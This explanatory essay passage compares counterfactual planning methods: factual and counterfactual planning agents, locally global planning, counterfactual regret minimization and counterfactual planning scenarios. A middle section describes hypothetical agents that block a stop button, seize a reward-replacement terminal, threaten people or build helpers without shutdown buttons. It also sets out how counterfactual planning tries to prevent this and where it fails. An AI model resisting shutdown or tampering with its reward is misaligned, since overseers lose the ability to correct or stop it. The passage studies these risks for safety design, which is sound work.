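Koen Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gives a formal version of the loop, the *factual planning agent*. Each time step adds an entry to a record o, consisting of the old state, the action and the new state. A learning system 𝓛 turns the record into a prediction function L = 𝓛(o), which should approximate the real environment. Starting from the current state s, the planner finds the policy that maximises the expected value of

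Σ γᵗ × Rₜ, summed over the time steps t.

Rₜ is the reward at step t, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action that this policy gives for s, then repeats the calculation at the next step.

A prediction function can fit the record perfectly and still be useless for comparing actions. If the boat has always taken heading A, every trip fits the rule "the boat ends up about 10 metres east, whatever the heading". Holtman describes an extreme case, a table that lists which state followed each recorded state and ignores the action. Designers can reduce this problem by having the agent sometimes act at random and by preferring simpler prediction functions. The factual planning agent also does not use predictions about its own choices when it plans, so it avoids the five-and-ten problem.

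### Plans instead of single actions

The loop doesn't specify whether the proposals in step 1 are single actions or whole plans. Researchers who build planning programs usually score a whole plan by its expected value and assume that decision theory justifies this. The philosopher John Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, argues that it does not. Under classical decision theory, an agent chooses each action by that action's own expected value, and a good plan may contain actions that would not be chosen this way. Since the two methods can recommend different actions, scoring whole plans by expected value can't follow from classical decision theory.

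In his example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built to carry one ton. The truck can carry both at once, but this may damage its springs. Suppose that delivering the gold is worth 10 and the silver 8, that each trip costs 1, and that overloading the truck has a 20% chance of causing damage that costs 20.

| Option | Value delivered | Expected cost | Expected value |
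|---|---|---|---|
| Take the gold | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Take the silver | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Take both on one trip | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Take the gold, then the silver | 18 | 2 | 16 |

The best single action is to overload the truck, but the agent does better by making two trips. Taking just the gold is a good choice only as part of the two-trip plan.

A defender of the classical theory could reply that taking the gold is worth 16, not 9, if the agent will then come back for the silver. Planning programs that work backwards from the end make this kind of calculation. Pollock anticipates part of this reply by allowing that an action may have no definite value in isolation, in which case the classical theory can't be applied to actions one at a time. Either way, the agent has to consider what it will do next, so the dispute is partly about what to call an action.

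His objection to the obvious repair, choosing the plan with the highest expected value, is more serious. Suppose an office robot must deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 5, delivering it to office 2 is worth 4, and recharging the robot's battery afterward adds 3. Delivering to office 1 is better than delivering to office 2, but worse than delivering to office 2 and recharging, which is worth 7. That plan is in turn worse than delivering to office 1 and recharging, which is worth 8. Since the robot can nearly always add another useful errand, almost every plan has a better alternative, and the rule would forbid the robot to adopt it.

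The rule could apply to plans that cover the rest of the agent's existence, because nobody can add an errand to them. But an agent that distinguishes situations by only 300 yes-or-no features would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. General instructions could cover many situations at once, but he doesn't believe they would make the task feasible for any real agent.

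His remedy, *locally global planning*, uses a *master plan*, which combines all the plans the agent has adopted so far. The agent judges a change C by the difference it makes to the master plan M:

value of C = expected utility of M after the change − expected utility of M.

Making the change is rational if this difference is positive. If the truck's master plan is to take both metals at once, replacing that trip with two separate ones adds 16 − 13 = 3. Replacing it with the gold trip alone would lose 4, so an agent that considered only one new trip at a time would miss the improvement. The robot can adopt the delivery to office 1 first, because it improves on doing nothing, and add recharging later.

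The agent acts on the best master plan it has found so far and never stops looking for a better one. Pollock contrasts this with Herbert Simon's *satisficing*, in which an agent accepts any plan that reaches a fixed threshold and remains content with it.

The remedy depends on finding good changes among infinitely many. Pollock suggests that the agent work backwards from its goals to small plans and assume that each one adds its own value to the master plan, unless there is a reason to think otherwise. For example, a lavish dinner is worth less right after a pie-eating contest. The agent should look for such interference and repair it, perhaps by reordering the plans. This seems reasonable for unrelated errands, but less convincing when every errand uses the same battery or the same hour, because the plans will then usually interfere.

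The agent may also be unable to do what it chooses. Suppose someone offers a woman $10 to wiggle her left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle her right one, which is temporarily paralysed. It is true that she will get $100 if she wiggles the right one, but the finger has only a 5% chance of recovering in time, so trying is worth $5. Pollock therefore scores an action by how much value trying it would add, multiplied by the probability that the agent will be able to try. He scores plans in a similar way.

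### Counterfactual regret minimization

In poker, the result of an action also depends on an opponent who hides her cards and may adapt. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced *counterfactual regret minimization*, a method for such games. A program that knows the rules plays both sides for many rounds and adjusts both policies as it goes. It treats all situations that look the same to a player as one decision point, so each point covers every hand the opponent might hold.

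For each action a at a decision point, the program calculates

regret of a = w × (value of a − value of the current policy).

The values are expected winnings if both players follow their current policies for the rest of the game. The weight w is the probability that chance and the other player would bring the game to this point if the player always chose the moves that lead there.

Suppose two actions are worth 3 and 1, and the policy plays them equally often, so the decision point is worth 2. If w is 0.4, the regrets are 0.4 × (3 − 2) = 0.4 and 0.4 × (1 − 2) = −0.4. The program adds up each action's regrets over the rounds, counts any negative total as zero, and plays the actions in proportion to their totals. After one round, the totals are 0.4 and 0, so the next policy always plays the first action.

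The opponent's policy changes too, so the first action may not remain the better one. Suppose that in round 2 the actions are worth 0 and 2, and w is 0.5.

| Round | How often the policy plays each action | Values | Weight | Regrets | Totals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 3, 1 | 0.4 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.4, −0.4 |
| 2 | 100%, 0% | 0, 2 | 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 3 | 40%, 60% | | | | |

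The method is counterfactual because w leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the point. If w included that probability, every regret would be zero at a point her policy never reaches, and the program would learn nothing about how to play there. Like the agent that always takes the $5, the program might then keep avoiding a promising line of play because it had never learned to play it well.

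The program averages over the cards the opponent might hold, which it can do because it knows the rules and both players' policies. It doesn't use the result of a hand to infer which cards she held, so these are not hindsight counterfactuals about one particular hand.

Zinkevich and colleagues show that minimising counterfactual regret at each decision point also minimises regret over the whole game. Regret over the whole game is how much more the player would have won with the best single policy. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, the players' *average* policies then approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. The latest policy may keep swinging back and forth, as in the table. An equilibrium policy protects a player against strong opponents, but it may win less against a weak opponent than a policy designed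 to exploit that opponent's mistakes.

The method solved simplified versions of limit Texas hold'em with as many as 10¹² states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. The original version goes through the whole game repeatedly, which is impractical for larger games. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* reports that the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, which played against human professionals, used variants that sample parts of the game to work out their overall strategies.

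A policy for a simplified game may do badly in the real one. If the simplification treats two different hands as the same, the program has to play them alike, and an opponent who notices may exploit this. The regret calculation can't detect this weakness because it uses the simplified rules.

### Planning in an altered world

In Holtman's *counterfactual planning*, designers deliberately give the planner an inaccurate model, whereas the designers of a poker program want its model to match the game as closely as is practical. Holtman proposes this for hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. The concern is that people will describe the goal slightly wrongly, and that a powerful agent will achieve it as described, with harmful side effects.

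The design uses two diagrams. The *learning world* represents the real environment, in which the agent acts and collects its record o. The *planning world* is the model in which it compares policies. In the factual planning agent, the planning world is the best available forecast, built from the current state s, the learned function L and the reward function R. A counterfactual planner alters that forecast, finds the policy π\* that is best in the altered version, and performs the action π\*(s) in the real world. One simple alteration is to end the planning world after N steps, so that the agent has no reason to take actions whose benefits come only after that.

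A robot with a stop button shows why someone might want an agent to plan with a counterfactual model. Suppose the robot can make 10 paperclips in each of three steps, and a person will press the button after the first step. The robot could spend the first step blocking the button instead of making paperclips.

| What the robot does in the first step | Paperclips forecast if the button works | Paperclips forecast in the altered world, where the robot carries on regardless |
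|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips | 10 | 30 |
| Blocks the button | 20 | 20 |

A factual planner blocks the stop button, while a counterfactual planner makes paperclips, because the button doesn't work in its planning world and blocking it would gain nothing. The real button still works, so the robot makes 10 paperclips and stops.

The false forecast can also lead the robot to waste effort. Suppose the robot could spend the first step building a machine that makes 25 paperclips in each later step. In the planning world, this yields 50 paperclips, so the robot builds the machine. The person then presses the button, and the robot has made no paperclips. A factual planner that couldn't reach the button would have made 10.

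Holtman applies the same idea to a terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function. In one example, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a new function that gives it a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the next step. A factual planner enters the new function, and would fight people for the terminal even if it had only a 1% chance of winning. The counterfactual planner's model scores all future steps with the current reward function, so entering a new one brings no reward and the agent makes paperclips.

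A planner is *indifferent* to a variable X in its planning world if we can replace whatever determines X with any other rule and leave the expected utility unchanged. The formal result is that the planner is indifferent to X if the agent's decisions affect X but no chain of causes runs from a decision through X to the utility. Holtman regards this as almost a tautology, since a variable can't change the utility if it never feeds into it. In the terminal example, the planner is indifferent to all future signals from the terminal, so it has no direct incentive to control them.

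The result covers the signal but not the physical terminal, so it doesn't prove that the real machine is safe. The agent might take the terminal apart for scrap metal to make more paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap metal near the factory.

The alteration may also leave the button able to affect the robot's goal indirectly. A robot might consider threatening people into helping it make paperclips. The people in its planning world may still believe that the button works, and may give in sooner if they can't reach it. The robot then has a reason to block the button, even though pressing it wouldn't affect the robot in that world. In simulations from earlier work, the modelled people attacked an agent because their input terminal did nothing, and this changed the real agent's behaviour in unexpected ways.

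Errors in the learned model are another danger. An action that looks harmless in the planning world may destroy the stop button in the real one. A random action that the agent takes to learn may also destroy it. The agent may also build a second machine to help it, probably without a stop button, because a button wouldn't increase paperclip production in the planning world. Holtman considers this last problem unsolved in general and recommends using several independent safeguards.

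People usually use a structural causal model to find out what would happen if something were different. The ski instructors' theory was approximate, but they used it in this way, to find out what would have happened to the student. The robot's designers, however, choose its planning world for the behaviour it produces, not to find out what would happen if someone pressed the button.

### Changing the problem

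A designer who wants different behaviour could also use a program to find which change would produce it. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) study this question in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*. Their planning problems consist of a set of true-or-false facts, the actions and their preconditions, the initial state, and the goal. The user adds a desired property of the plan, written in a logic with terms such as "eventually" and "until". A *counterfactual scenario* is the problem that results from making the fewest permitted changes needed for its plans to have that property.

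In one example, a driver has to take meat from a depot to a butchery and coffee beans from the depot to a coffee shop. The truck is at the depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop and can't walk between them, so no plan exists. If the driver started at the depot, he could load both items, drive to the butchery, unload the meat, and take the coffee to the shop. His starting position is therefore one thing to change to make the task solvable.

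Such changes need limits. Gigante and colleagues count each altered fact in the initial state as one change, so moving the driver takes two changes, one to remove him from the coffee shop and one to place him at the depot. Unless the user adds a plausibility condition to exclude it, a program could solve the problem with one change by putting him in both places at once. The number of changes also doesn't measure how expensive they are. If the initial state includes the road map, building a new road counts as one change, while moving the driver counts as two.

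An *existential* scenario has at least one plan with the desired property. In a *universal* scenario, every valid plan has it, and at least one valid plan exists. Requiring a valid plan rules out problems that have no plans, for which "every plan brings the truck back to the depot" is trivially true. The user could ensure that the truck comes back by adding its return to the goal.

Gigante and colleagues prove that finding a scenario is usually in the same complexity class as finding a plan. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, which roughly means a computer can solve them with moderate memory but may need a very long time. This holds for changes to the initial state or the goal, and for existential scenarios that change actions' preconditions. Universal scenarios that change preconditions may be harder, but they prove only an upper limit on the difficulty of finding these.

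Two problems in the same class can still require very different amounts of work. The proof for initial states involves testing every state within the permitted number of changes. With 40 facts and up to three changes, that means 10,701 tests, each of which may be as hard as the original planning problem. The paper shows that the search is possible in principle, but it leaves efficient algorithms to future work and doesn't show that the search is fast enough for a real delivery firm.

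The user here learns what would make a plan possible, whereas the driver in McCarthy's story hears what would have happened on one particular pass. Someone who can move the driver can use this information as an action conditional, but its value depends on the model. If the model omits a footpath between the coffee shop and the depot, the program will recommend moving the driver even though the driver could have walked.

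### How the designs compare

| Design | Counterfactual knowledge it needs | Computing cost | Effect of a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planning loop | What would follow from each action | Rises steeply with the number of steps | Poor choices, until the agent tries the actions it has misjudged |
| Locally global planning | What would follow from each change to the master plan | One comparison per proposed change, with no fixed end | The agent adopts plans that interfere with each other |
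| Counterfactual regret minimization | What each action would win, even at points the player avoids | Many passes through the game, or through samples of it | A good policy for the wrong game |
| Counterfactual planning | What would follow from each action in a deliberately altered world | Similar to the basic loop | Damage that the planning world doesn't predict |
| Counterfactual scenarios | Which plans would work in each altered problem | Possibly a full planning problem for each alteration | A change that is useless or unnecessary |

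All five designs need predictions about actions, plans or problems that the agent may never encounter, so a record of what usually happens is not enough. None of them requires knowledge of what would have happened in a particular past case. The boat's program can use such knowledge when it updates its model, but it could produce the same forecast by keeping an estimate of the current.

The basic loop can require a lot of computation even in a small world. With five possible actions, there are nearly ten million sequences of ten steps, so a practical planner examines only some of them. Planning in an altered world adds little computation because the planner still searches one world, but a search for scenarios may have to cover thousands.

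Observation corrects some errors more easily than others. The boat's program can correct its prediction about heading B by taking that heading, but a poker program can play against itself for years without detecting that its designers got a rule wrong. In counterfactual planning, the planning world differs from experience on purpose, because it leaves out the effect of a button that does stop the real robot. If the program corrected this difference as an error, it would start protecting itself from the button. Holtman's design prevents this by separating learning from planning. The learning system uses what really happened, and the agent removes the button's effect from the planning world each time it plans.
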